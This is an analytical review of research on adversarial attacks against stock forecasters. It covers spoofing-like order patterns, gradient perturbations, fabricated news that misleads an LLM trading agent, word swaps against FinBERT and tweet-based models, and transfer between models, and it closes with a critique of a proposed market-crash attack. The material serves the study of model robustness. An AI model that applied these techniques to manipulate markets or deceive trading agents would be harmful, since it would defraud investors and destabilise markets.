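An Nvidia share cost about $180 at the time and a Ford share about $9, so an attacker with $100,000 could post orders for about 560 Nvidia shares or 11,000 Ford shares. A one-minute input has 6,000 snapshots with 20 prices in each, which makes 120,000 places for an order. If each order were for one share, the Nvidia orders would fill fewer than one in 200 of those places, and the Ford orders about one in eleven.

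Nvidia also had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume, and each added share has a larger effect in a thin order book. For example, if one book held 100,000 shares and another held 2,000, adding one share priced five cents away from the average would move the average by 0.00005 cents in the first book and 0.0025 cents in the second, a step 50 times as large. Rounded orders closely follow the computed pattern when the steps are small, but with large steps, rounding can distort the pattern so much that it no longer pushes the forecast in the intended direction.

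The experiment's rounding rule probably made this worse. It rounded any fraction of at least 0.05 up to a whole share, so a pattern spread thinly over many prices and moments could grow up to twentyfold and hit the capital limit early. Consistent with this, the orders against the linear model and the MLP made up about 2.5% of all shares on the Nvidia book, compared with 0.4% for Ford, but overturned far fewer forecasts for Nvidia.

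With only three stocks, the experiment can't separate the effect of a high share price from that of low volume. Goldblum and colleagues also limit their conclusion to models that take the size-weighted average as input. A forecaster that used the prices of completed trades would lack this protection, because its inputs don't depend on the number of shares in the order book.

### An attacker who knows the future

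Goldblum and colleagues call this first attack "entirely unrealistic". The attacker must know whether the price is about to rise, fall or stay flat, since the goal is to turn a correct forecast into a wrong one. The attacker also sees the whole minute of trading before choosing the first order, and knows every parameter of the model. Accuracy can fall to 7% only if the attacker knows the coming price move, because otherwise the attack would also turn some wrong forecasts into correct ones by accident. Goldblum and colleagues then computed fixed sequences of orders that need none of this knowledge.

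The simulation also leaves everyone else's orders unchanged. In a live market, other traders' programs might respond to the new orders within the same minute, which could change both the model's input and the attacker's losses. The average cost of less than a dollar per attack therefore applies only if those programs don't react.

In one example that Goldblum and colleagues plot, the computed orders cluster at the edges of the order book, a pattern they compare to spoofing. A spoofer places orders to fake supply or demand, often intending to cancel them before anyone accepts. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made this illegal in the United States. The attack produced a similar pattern using the model's gradient, without being programmed to imitate spoofing, so Goldblum and colleagues describe spoofing as a hand-made adversarial perturbation. Hofweber and colleagues add that US law also forbids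 trading simply to change a stock's price, even if the trader isn't seeking a profit, though they expect this to matter little to a hostile state.

### Attacking an index through some of its stocks

An index forecaster may take the prices of many companies as input, but an attacker may be able to change only a few of them. Hofweber and colleagues propose handling this case with a sparse perturbation, which leaves the other prices unchanged.

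Suppose the forecaster reads several past returns of each stock. Let gᵢₜ be the sensitivity of the index forecast to the return of stock i at time t, and let M be the set of stocks that the attacker can change. If each of their returns can move by at most ε, the lowest forecast the attacker can reach is approximately

f(x) − ε · Σ |gᵢₜ|,

where the sum covers only the stocks in M. This is the sign method from before, with every other stock's change set to zero. If the original forecast is +0.03% and ε is 0.1 percentage points, the sensitivities in M must add up to more than 0.3 to produce a predicted fall.

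The sensitivity, or predictive weight, of a stock's past return is how much the forecast of the index's next move changes when that return changes. It isn't determined by the stock's index weight, which is how much the index moves now when the stock moves. The table shows an invented index of three stocks, with one past return for each, and the effect of lowering each return by 0.5 percentage points.

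| Stock | Index weight | Predictive weight | Change in the index now | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.02 | −0.30 points | −0.01 points |
| B | 38% | 0.04 | −0.19 points | −0.02 points |
| C | 2% | 0.10 | −0.01 points | −0.05 points |

Company C might be a supplier whose shares react to news before those of its larger customers. Its price barely affects the index, but it is the model's best predictor of where the index will go.

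Predictive weights can also be large simply because two inputs are nearly identical. If two stocks have almost the same returns, a model that gives them weights of 0.50 and −0.45 makes almost the same forecasts on past data as one that gives them 0.05 and 0, so training may not settle on the smaller weights. Lowering only the first stock's return by 0.1 points lowers the forecast by 0.05 points in the first model and by 0.005 in the second. The first model is ten times as sensitive to this change, though it is about equally accurate on past data. The altered data would look odd, however, because the two returns normally match.

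Many forecasters read the index's own past returns as well, and here edited data and real prices can have opposite effects. In a dataset, an attacker can change a stock and leave the index as it was. In a real market, the index moves with the stock, so the total sensitivity to the stock's return is

g_stock + w · g_index,

where w is the stock's index weight. Suppose the model in the table also reads the latest index return, with a sensitivity of −0.10 because it expects moves to reverse. For stock A, the total is 0.02 + 0.60 × (−0.10) = −0.04. Lowering A's return in the data alone would lower the forecast, but a real fall in A's price would raise it. For stock C the total is 0.098, almost the same as before.

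*A Dual-Stage Attention-Based Recurrent Neural Network for Time Series Prediction* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that predicts the Nasdaq-100 using the minute-by-minute prices of 81 constituent companies as inputs, with data from July to December 2016. The network reads ten minutes of prices and calculates at every step how much attention to give each company, so a company's influence isn't tied to its index weight.

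The network receives the companies' prices for the same minute as the index value it predicts. It can therefore calculate much of the answer as a weighted average of those prices, and its sensitivity to each company's latest price should be close to that company's index weight. An attack through real trades would make little sense against such a model, because pushing a company's shares down would also lower the index, and the lower prediction would be correct. An attack can exploit the difference between a company's weight in the prediction and its weight in the index only if the model forecasts a later value.

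### What experiments on sparse attacks have measured

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* tests whether changing some series can mislead the forecast for another. It opens with a scenario in which an attacker invests in some stocks to mislead the forecast for a different one, but its data cover electricity, road traffic, taxi rides and web traffic.

The attack searches for the perturbation δ that brings the average forecast closest to a chosen target. No single change may exceed a limit η, at most κ series may change, and the series whose forecast is under attack must stay the same. Finding the best set of series exactly is impractical because there are too many possible combinations. Instead, the attack computes changes for all the series by gradient steps, adds up the sizes of the changes in each series, keeps the κ series with the largest totals, and undoes the changes to the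 rest.

In a set of ten electricity series, changing one of the nine series other than the target raised the forecast error by 20%, and changing five raised it by 102%. A second version of the attack, which picks the series at random from a learned probability distribution, raised the error by about 215% when it changed five.

The road traffic results were weaker. With the first version, changing one or three series made the forecasts slightly more accurate, lowering the error from 0.228 to 0.219 with one and to 0.215 with three. Changing five series raised the error by 21%. One possible reason is that the attack computes changes that work together and then discards most of them.

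No published experiment appears to have attacked an index forecaster through the prices of its constituents. The closest studies, such as Luszczynski's, use many S&P 500 stocks but alter each stock's own history to change the forecast for that stock. Hofweber and colleagues cite the results of Nehemya and colleagues on S&P 500 stocks as a sign that index attacks are feasible, but those results also concern one stock at a time. The electricity experiment supports the mathematics of sparse attacks, but it can't show how strongly real index forecasts depend on a few companies or how far those companies' prices would have to move.

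### A single changed value

A perturbation can also be limited to a few time steps. In *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022) changed a single value in each input. Their forecaster, a convolutional network, read 30 daily price changes of Google stock and output "buy" or "sell" for 14 days later. They trained it on data from 2006 to 2014 and attacked it on data up to 2018.

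For each window, the attack uses the gradient to create 30 candidate perturbations, each changing one day's value, and keeps the one that raises the model's loss the most. Gallagher and colleagues allowed a change of $10.42, twice the standard deviation of the daily price changes. They compared this with the ordinary sign method, which could change all 30 values by up to $4.55 each, the average daily change.

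The single-value attack did about half as much damage as the sign method, both to the correlation between predicted and actual classes and to the profit in a trading simulation. It changed its one value by more than twice as much as the sign method changed each value, but its total change was 8% as large ($10.42 against $136.50). Both attacks used the actual outcomes to compute the loss, and the study included no comparison with random changes.

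The perturbation changes far more prices than inputs. The inputs are differences between successive prices, so adding $10.42 to one of them raises every later price in the window. An attacker might therefore have to hold the stock at a new level for weeks, and Gallagher and colleagues point out that other investors could trade the price back. The attack also selects the day separately for each window, so consecutive forecasts may require changes on different days.

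Edited data may break other links between inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* applied the sign method to several inputs for Google stock, including trading volume, and raised the forecast errors of three networks by 13% to 16%. The attack doesn't link its changes in volume to its changes in price, whereas a real trade adds to the volume and can also move the price. Those percentages therefore don't measure what an attacker could achieve by trading.

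### Changing the text

Posting a message costs almost nothing compared with moving a price, so experiments on text limit the words an attacker may change rather than the money they may spend. They usually also require the new text to keep the original's meaning, since without that requirement the attack may just be a lie. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and US stocks lost $136 billion in value within about a minute. That message would have misled human readers too, and *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* describes the case but doesn't count it as an adversarial attack.

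*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tests false reports of this kind on a trading agent built on a language model. Over 10,000 decisions on 15 stocks, fabricated news, such as a report that a chief executive had been arrested overnight, succeeded 62% of the time on average. The experiment ran in a simulator on historical data. Selling after a report of an arrest is a sensible response, so these results measure the agent's reliance on its news feed more than any weakness to small perturbations.

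In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) generate fluent text intended to keep the original meaning while changing the model's output. They report a success rate of 93.4% on financial language models such as FinBERT, which labels financial text as positive, negative or neutral.

Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, changed the meaning of sentences and counted how often the sentiment label stayed the same. They used a language model to replace a key term in each of 317 sentences with its opposite, such as "profit" with "loss", while keeping names and numbers unchanged. FinBERT's label stayed the same in 288 cases, or 91%. For example, it labelled a sentence about rising operating profit positive, and did the same when the sentence said that operating *cost*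 had risen. The label stayed the same for 94% of the sentences originally labelled negative and 90% of those originally labelled positive.

Cioboata and Bildea count an attack as successful whenever the label stays the same. A model that labelled every sentence "positive" would therefore fail every time, so the 91% figure shows insensitivity to key words, but doesn't show that an attacker can steer the output. The correct new label is unclear for four sentences originally labelled neutral. The study also did not measure forecasts or trades.

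A changed label or an accepted headline doesn't always change the trade. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes AutoRedTrader, an experiment that generated fake financial news and refined it according to a trading agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade. In another experiment in the survey, researchers altered headlines on a single day, using look-alike letters and hidden text. FinBERT was wrong about 67% or 99% of them, depending on the method, and annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 in the worst case.

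*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* tests an attack on three models that use tweets and past prices to predict whether a stock will rise or fall the next day. The data cover 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. The attacker can't edit other people's tweets, so the attacker adds a quote tweet that copies an existing tweet with one word deleted or replaced by a near-synonym. In one example, changing "filled" to "exercised" in a tweet about a company's demerger turned a predicted rise into a predicted fall. The attack leaves the price inputs unchanged, on the assumption that nobody can alter them.

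When the attack replaced one word, it reversed 12% to 20% of the forecasts, compared with 5% to 12% for a random replacement. Deleting a word worked less well, and for one model the computed deletions did no better than random ones: both reversed about 12%. Letting the attack change more words or tweets helped only a little. All these rates cover only forecasts that were initially correct, so the attacker again knew the outcome in advance.

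In a trading simulation, the attack caused additional losses of 23% to 32% of the starting capital. An investor who began with $10,000 and followed one of the models had $7,500 left after about two years without an attack, and $4,300 with the stronger version of the attack. The investor bought only stocks that the model expected to rise. If the attack targeted only correct forecasts in the simulation, as it did in the rest of the study, every reversed forecast either cancelled a profitable purchase or added a losing one. An attacker who didn't know the outcomes would also have prevented some bad purchases, so the loss would have been smaller.

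The models came from academic research and probably weren't in direct use for trading, according to IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*. In the same article, Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, says an attacker doesn't need access to an investor's model or data. The experiment doesn't test that claim, because it attacked the same model that was used to compute every changed word.

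## Why a perturbation built on one forecaster works on another

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker computes the perturbation on the model it has to fool. Investment firms keep their forecasters private, so an outsider has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model the attacker trains or downloads, and hope that it also works on the firm's model. When it does, the perturbation is said to transfer.

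Hofweber and colleagues' argument depends on transfer because their attacker never sees the forecasters that firms use. They expect perturbations to be "very transferable", even between models with different architectures, because firms probably train on much the same public data as the attacker would, such as past prices, trading volumes and economic indicators. Their evidence comes from other researchers' results, mostly on image classifiers, and they ran no experiment of their own.

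### Patterns that several models learn

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reports that adversarial examples often work on a second model with a different architecture or different training data, as long as both models perform the same task. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives a simple example of two logistic regressions trained on separate sets of images to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Each turns a weighted sum of the pixels into a probability. The two models learned similar weights, so a change that fools one will usually fool the other.

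*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the answer well but that a small change can destroy. Training favors any pattern that improves a model's predictions, however fragile. Two models trained on similar data therefore tend to learn the same fragile patterns, and a perturbation that disturbs such a pattern affects both. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) refines this account by arguing that the fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as the sturdier ones.

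For a forecaster, such a pattern might be that a sharp rise in the last minute tends to reverse. It is fragile because a tiny change to one price can create or remove the rise.

This explains why transfer is possible, but it doesn't predict how well a particular perturbation will transfer. The survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that transfer doesn't always happen and that its causes are not well understood. For linear models, at least, the size of the effect follows from the two models' gradients.

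### How far the second forecast moves

Let g₁, …, gₙ be the sensitivities of the surrogate's forecast to its n inputs, and h₁, …, hₙ those of the target model, the one the attacker wants to fool. The attacker knows only the surrogate, so the sign method sets each change to δᵢ = −ε · sign(gᵢ). In a linear target model, each change moves the forecast by hᵢδᵢ. The total shift is

−ε · Σ hᵢ · sign(gᵢ).

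Perturbing an input pushes the target's forecast down if the two models' sensitivities to that input have the same sign, and up if the signs differ. The forecast falls most when all the signs match. It then falls by ε · Σ|hᵢ|, the same amount as if the attacker had used the target's own gradient.

The six-price example shows how much the result can vary. Its perturbation lowered the forecast of the model it was built on from +0.05% to −0.04%. Suppose two other models receive the same altered prices. A momentum model, which forecasts that recent moves will continue, gives each of the five returns a weight of 0.10, while a reversal model, which forecasts that they will reverse, gives each a weight of −0.10.

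| Log price | Change | Sensitivity, surrogate | Sensitivity, momentum | Sensitivity, reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | +0.1% | −0.05 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| p₁ | −0.1% | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| p₂ | +0.1% | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| p₃ | −0.1% | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| p₄ | +0.1% | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| p₅ | −0.1% | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| **Shift in forecast (points)** | | **−0.09** | **−0.02** | **+0.02** |

The attack lowers the momentum model's forecast only from +0.07% to +0.05%, so that model still predicts a rise. It raises the reversal model's forecast from −0.07% to −0.05%, which is a smaller predicted fall. Momentum and reversal are both common trading strategies, as Goldblum and colleagues note, so a perturbation meant to make models predict a decline could push some firms' forecasts up.

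The momentum model's forecast barely changes because the model is insensitive to small price changes, not because its gradient disagrees with the surrogate's. The gradients' signs match for both prices that affect the momentum model, and no other perturbation within the budget would lower its forecast further. An attacker would need a budget of 0.35% per price to bring the forecast to zero, about six times what the surrogate required.

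*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) separates these two influences, the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's. They are easiest to see with an L2 budget. The best perturbation for the surrogate then points directly against its gradient, and the target's forecast shifts by

−ε · ‖h‖ · cos θ,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found support for the influence of size in an image experiment. Altered images with larger gradients on the target model tended to transfer better, whatever surrogate or attack had produced them.

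A perturbation that transfers only partly can still change the sign of a forecast. In the opening example, a perturbation of 100 returns lowered the forecast by 0.1 points, from +0.03% to −0.07%. Suppose another model makes the same initial forecast and has sensitivities of the same size, but their signs match the surrogate's for only 66 of the 100 returns. The same perturbation then lowers its forecast by 0.032 points, just enough to make it negative. With 50 matches, the number expected by chance, the forecast wouldn't change.

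Two models can also make nearly identical forecasts on almost all past data and still have very different gradients. In the earlier example of two stocks with almost the same returns, one model gave them weights of 0.50 and −0.45 and the other gave them 0.05 and 0. An attack on the first model lowers the first stock's return by 0.1 points and raises the second's by the same amount. The first model's forecast falls by 0.095 points, and the second model's falls by 0.005. Evidence that firms' forecasters often agree would therefore not show that perturbations transfer between them.

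### Transfer between models of the same stock

Nehemya and colleagues tested transfer between fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on IBM and Apple stock. They computed a fixed perturbation on each network and applied it to the other two. Across the twelve combinations, the second network forecast an increase on 93.2% to 95.0% of the altered inputs. If about half of its forecasts were already "increase", as in their main experiment, the perturbation changed nearly nine in ten of the rest to "increase". The perturbations altered the price by an average of 0.022% to 0.028%.

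These are the highest transfer rates in any of the market studies, but the networks differed only in architecture. Both networks in each pair were trained on the same stock over the same months, made the same kind of forecast and used the same 17 input features. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that the shared preprocessing code explains the result. Both networks could also learn the same obvious rule, based on the slope of the last five minutes.

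The result is still relevant to firms that use the same software. Nehemya and colleagues describe an attacker who builds a perturbation against a popular open-source trading program and affects everyone who runs it. They argue that inexperienced traders may use similar models because few such programs exist. This argument does not apply to a large firm with its own features and code.

Goldblum and colleagues tested transfer with simulated orders for Ford shares. They computed fixed sequences of orders on the linear model and on the MLP, then tested each sequence on all three models. Each sequence specifies how many shares to add at each moment and level of the order book, such as the third-best selling price. The attacker can therefore prepare it without knowing what the share price will be. The table gives the proportion of correct forecasts outside the target class that the orders changed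 to that class.

| Model under attack | Orders built on the linear model | Orders built on the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| MLP | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The orders built on the MLP fooled the LSTM more often than they fooled the MLP. This fits the suspicion that the LSTM's gradient is a poor guide for building an attack, a problem Goldblum and colleagues call "gradient masking". A pattern found on another model can still work because finding it doesn't require the LSTM's gradient. Goldblum and colleagues' earlier attack, which used that gradient, overturned 40% of the LSTM's correct Ford forecasts, so a fixed sequence from another model did about as well with far less information.

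The linear model complicates this explanation. Orders built on the MLP fooled it more often than orders built on the linear model itself, even though the MLP's orders were smaller (0.8% of the shares on the book, against 1.0%). A linear model can't mask its gradient in this way, since its sensitivity to each average price is the same for every input. The search on the linear model must have missed better orders, and differences in search quality may explain part of the LSTM result too. The LSTM was also the easiest model to fool with either set of orders, so its forecasts may change readily under any disturbance. Ruling this out would require knowing how often random orders of the same size produce the target class, which the study doesn't report.

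Goldblum and colleagues could interpret the patterns they found. To make a model forecast a fall, the attacker places sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. They describe this sequence as imitating downward momentum, but elsewhere they say that such patterns make the model predict a reversal. Reversal fits the arithmetic better, because sell orders are priced above the average of the whole book, so adding them raises the size-weighted average price that the models take as input. The sequence pushes that average up, down and up again, and the models forecast a fall from the high point at the end.

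Expecting a reversal may be a sensible rule for this kind of data, since a large order moves the average when it arrives, and the average moves back when somebody fills or cancels the order. All three models learned from the same 16 days of trading in Ford shares, so they could easily have learned the same rule. A model that had learned to follow momentum would forecast a rise in response to these orders.

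*Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* also reports that adversarial examples transfer between convolutional, LSTM and GRU networks (a GRU, like an LSTM, is a recurrent network). Again, the networks differ in architecture but share their data and inputs.

### Weaker transfer on electricity and traffic data

Su and colleagues found much weaker transfer among four forecasting networks called FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer. The networks differ in design but were trained on the same data and take the same inputs. The table shows how much the attacks raised the average squared error on the network used to compute the perturbation and on the other three. All the perturbations had to be time-consistent, including those from the sign method.

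| Data | Sign method, same network | Sign method, other networks | Time-consistent attack, same network | Time-consistent attack, other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 6.1% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Electricity consumption | 8.0% | 4.4% | 25.7% | 8.0% |
| Road traffic | 3.1% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 2.1% |

SegRNN was the best surrogate. When Su and colleagues built the perturbations on it, the sign method and its iterative versions raised the other networks' errors by 4% to 7% on the transformer and consumption data and by about 2% on traffic. Their own time-consistent attack raised them by 8.9%, 11.4% and 4.2%, respectively.

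A network that is easy to attack isn't necessarily a good surrogate. On electricity consumption data, the time-consistent attack raised iTransformer's own error by 55.6%, but the same perturbation raised the other networks' errors by only 4.1%, so most of iTransformer's weakness was specific to that network. A perturbation built on SegRNN raised SegRNN's own error by 14.8% and the other networks' errors by 11.4%.

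The study didn't test random changes of the same size. The nearest substitute is an attack that searches without a gradient, which had little effect on any of the networks. Its perturbations changed the other networks' errors by between −1% and +1% on average, so the gradient attacks' effect on other networks seems to come from more than general disturbance. On the traffic data, however, every perturbation built on another network made SegRNN slightly more accurate, lowering its error by up to 3.8%.

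The contrast was greatest when Su and colleagues lifted the time-consistency constraint in their test on traffic data, with TimesNet as the surrogate. The sign method then raised TimesNet's error by 86%, but the other networks' errors by an average of only 0.17%. The time-consistent attack raised TimesNet's error much less, but the other networks' errors slightly more, by 0.9%.

Su and colleagues also plotted the perturbations generated from each of the four networks for one traffic sample. Those from an ordinary attack with momentum looked chaotic and differed greatly between networks, while those from the time-consistent attack followed similar paths. The time-consistent attack adds up the gradients from different windows, so parts specific to one window tend to cancel. What remains is more likely to reflect patterns that other networks have also learned.

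These results suggest that similar training data isn't enough for strong transfer. The four networks were trained on identical data for the same forecasting task, yet most of the error added by the strongest attacks on the surrogate didn't transfer to the other networks. The data were also far more regular than stock returns. The attacks aimed only to increase error, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often a targeted attack would change the sign of a return forecast.

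Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) use "transferability" in a different sense in *GENADA*. They train a second network, the generator, to produce perturbations that fool a time series classifier, and they report that this still works when the two networks have different architectures. However, training the generator requires the classifier's gradient at every step, so the attacker needs full access to the classifier before the attack. In another version, the generator learns to copy perturbations that an iterative attack has already computed on the classifier.

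The single-step generator changed between 19% and 97% of the classifications, depending on the dataset and the classifier. These are the best rates among all the generators tried, on three small datasets, none of which contain financial data. They show that a network can learn to produce perturbations quickly, without a new gradient calculation for each input, but not that a perturbation built on one classifier fools another that the attacker has never accessed.

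### What makes a better surrogate

Running an iterative attack for more steps strengthens it against the surrogate but can weaken transfer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found that the gradients of two image classifiers can grow further apart as the attack proceeds. The later steps then exploit details of the surrogate that the other model doesn't share.

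Su and colleagues' results show the same effect in forecasting. On electricity consumption, with TimesNet as the surrogate, the iterative sign method raised TimesNet's own error slightly more than a single step did (6.9% against 6.6%), but it raised the other networks' errors less (2.1% against 3.8%). Adding momentum increased the other networks' errors by 2.8% instead of 2.1%.

The surrogate's training also affects transfer. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) studied adversarial training, a defence in which a model learns from perturbed inputs to become harder to fool. They used standard and adversarially trained versions of four image classifier designs as surrogates to attack both versions of eight larger classifiers. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 altered images, so a lower number means stronger transfer.

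| Surrogate | Standard target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks on both kinds of target, and the effect was largest when the target was also adversarially trained. Awad and colleagues then examined which pixels influenced the models most. In a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained model relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard model relied more on feather texture and background patches. They conclude that perturbations aimed at features such as the head and legs transfer better because other models use those features too.

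The attack allowed changes of up to 16 steps on the 0–255 scale, eight times the limit used in the targets' adversarial training. Without adversarial training, perturbations also transferred well between closely related designs, such as a small and a large version of the same network.

It isn't clear whether this would carry over to forecasters, since a price series may contain no feature as stable as an ostrich's head. One reason it might is that training a linear model against sign-method perturbations penalises the sum of the absolute sensitivities, which pushes small weights towards zero. If most of those small weights reflect chance patterns in the training data, removing them leaves a surrogate whose gradient is more likely to match another model's.

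### Five ways that forecasters can differ

The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* distinguishes transfer between models with different architectures or training data, between learning techniques, and between tasks. A private index forecaster could differ from an attacker's surrogate in at least five ways, but the market studies discussed here test only one.

| Difference | Tested on market data? | How it could weaken transfer |
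|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes, by Nehemya and colleagues and Goldblum and colleagues, among others | The models may spread their weights differently over similar inputs |
| Training period | No | A pattern may fade or reverse from one period to another |
| Asset | No | The same pattern may predict different moves in another stock or index |
| Forecast horizon | No | A rise may tend to reverse within seconds but continue over weeks |
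| Input features | No | Preprocessing may remove the perturbation |

Nehemya and colleagues tested their perturbations on six later weeks using the same network. This shows that a perturbation works on new prices, but leaves open whether it works on a model trained in another period. They also attacked several stocks, but computed a new perturbation for each, so the results don't show whether one built for IBM would work on Apple.

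A difference in input features can make a perturbation disappear. Suppose another forecaster samples the series from the six-price example at half the frequency and uses only p₁, p₃ and p₅. The attack lowered all three by the same percentage, so the log returns between them don't change, and neither does the forecast.

Differences in horizon also make it less clear that two forecasters meet Papernot and colleagues' condition for transfer, which is that both models perform the same task. Predicting the next ten seconds and predicting the next ten days are both forecasting, but they may require different or even opposite weights.

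An attack on private index forecasters would probably face all five differences at once, and their combined effect could be large. As a hypothetical example, if each difference alone reduced the correlation between the two models' sensitivities to 0.8, and the five effects were independent, together they would reduce it to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

### Shared signal or shared noise

Any reasonable model will find the strong patterns in handwritten digits, but the patterns in daily stock returns are so weak that forecasters typically explain less than 1% of the variance on new data. Much of what a forecaster learns may therefore be noise, meaning accidental patterns in its training data that won't recur. If so, whether a perturbation transfers depends on whether the two models have learned the same noise.

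A simple linear model gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. Suppose two forecasters use the same n uncorrelated inputs, and each estimates its weights by ordinary least squares from N observations. The true relationship explains a share R² of the variance. In standardised units, the squares of the true weights add up to R² and the squares of the estimation errors to about n/N. If a share φ of the observations appears in both training sets, the cosine between the two gradients is approximately

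(R² + φ · n/N) / (R² + n/N).

If the weights also look like draws from a normal distribution, this number is the share of the maximum shift that a sign-method perturbation achieves on the other model. The table applies the formula to 100 inputs. Ten years of daily data provide about 2,500 observations.

| Variance explained | Observations | Separate training data | Half shared | Identical training data |
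|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1 |

When the signal is weak and the data are only daily, models trained on separate periods have little in common, and perturbations hardly transfer between them. Far more data would let these models learn the real pattern, if that pattern stayed the same throughout. But models trained on the same data agree perfectly however weak the signal is, because they have learned the same chance patterns.

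This partly supports Hofweber and colleagues. The S&P 500 has only one price history, so everyone who trains on the same years has the same accidental patterns in their data. Weak signals therefore don't rule out transfer, and they may make it depend more on shared public data than it does for images.

The perfect agreement in the last column, however, arises because least squares has only one solution for a given dataset with these inputs. Neural networks can reach different solutions from the same data, depending on their architecture, random starting weights and when training stops. The chaotic perturbations that Su and colleagues plotted came from four networks trained on identical data. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* treats this kind of instability as a third influence on transfer, after the size and alignment of the gradients, and measures it by how much the surrogate's loss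 at the attacked input would vary if the attacker trained the surrogate on a different sample.

The formula may also explain why perturbations transferred so well for Nehemya and colleagues. The slope of the last five minutes alone correlates at about 0.53 with the outcome their models predict, so R² is about 28%. With 17 inputs and roughly 1,200 separate 25-minute windows in the training period, the formula predicts agreement above 0.95 even between two models trained on entirely separate data. Daily index returns lack the strong pattern built into this outcome, so the 93–95% success rate is a poor guide to how well perturbations would transfer when the signal is weak.

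Understanding the market better would help an attacker only a limited amount. In the first row of the table, even a surrogate with the true weights would have a cosine of only √0.20, or about 0.45, with a firm's model, because noise makes up most of that model's gradient. A surrogate trained on half of the firm's data would reach 0.60. The attacker would gain more from knowing which years, inputs and training method the firm used, and a firm can keep these private even if the prices are public.

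## Could a fooled forecast bring down a market?

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a well-funded attacker could crash a stock market without seeing the forecasting models that investment firms use. They call this the Black Tuesday Attack, after the crash of October 1929. In their scenario, a state or a large company makes real trades that slightly change the prices of some stocks. The firms' models take those prices as input and predict with high confidence that the Nasdaq will fall steeply. The firms then sell, causing the fall that the models predicted.

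The argument depends on six premises:

1. Many investors act on what forecasters predict.
2. An attacker can make an index forecaster predict a steep fall by changing only a few of its inputs.
3. The attacker can bring about those changes in the real market.
4. The changes also fool the forecasters that firms actually use.
5. The firms then sell enough to make the forecast come true.
6. Other investors don't quickly recognise the fall as a mistake and reverse it.

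If other investors reverse the fall, the attacker causes only a brief dip. Hofweber and colleagues say the harm could range from a momentary loss of value to a recession.

Hofweber and colleagues report no experiment. They rely on other researchers' results for the separate parts of the attack and call some parts "understudied", though they see no obstacle in principle. They know of no adequate study of an attack that adapts while other prices move, or of a fixed perturbation that changes only a few stocks. They also don't say how large a fall would count as success. They require that "some fraction" of investors switch to selling and that the index drop by "a certain percentage".

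Even if each premise is plausible, the whole argument may not be. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be 26%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be 1.6%.

Hofweber and colleagues answer several practical difficulties by saying that the attack doesn't need to be sure of success, because an attacker can try repeatedly. How much repetition helps depends on why attempts fail. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success because other people's trades are unpredictable, twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the 5% instead expressed doubt about whether firms' forecasters share a weakness at all, the attempts would mostly fail together, and twenty would have little more chance of success than one. Each attempt also costs money and leaves trading records.

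### Who acts on a forecast

Investors use forecasting software, but it is less clear how many would sell because of a forecast. The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% used agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades, or planned to in the coming year.

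Some of the largest trading firms are similarly cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide on trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites the *Financial Times*.

The survey may understate how much trading follows forecasts automatically. Its question is about AI agents, and a simple program that sells whenever a forecast drops below a threshold might not count as one. The survey also covers banks, insurers and investment firms, so the 9% is not a share of trading.

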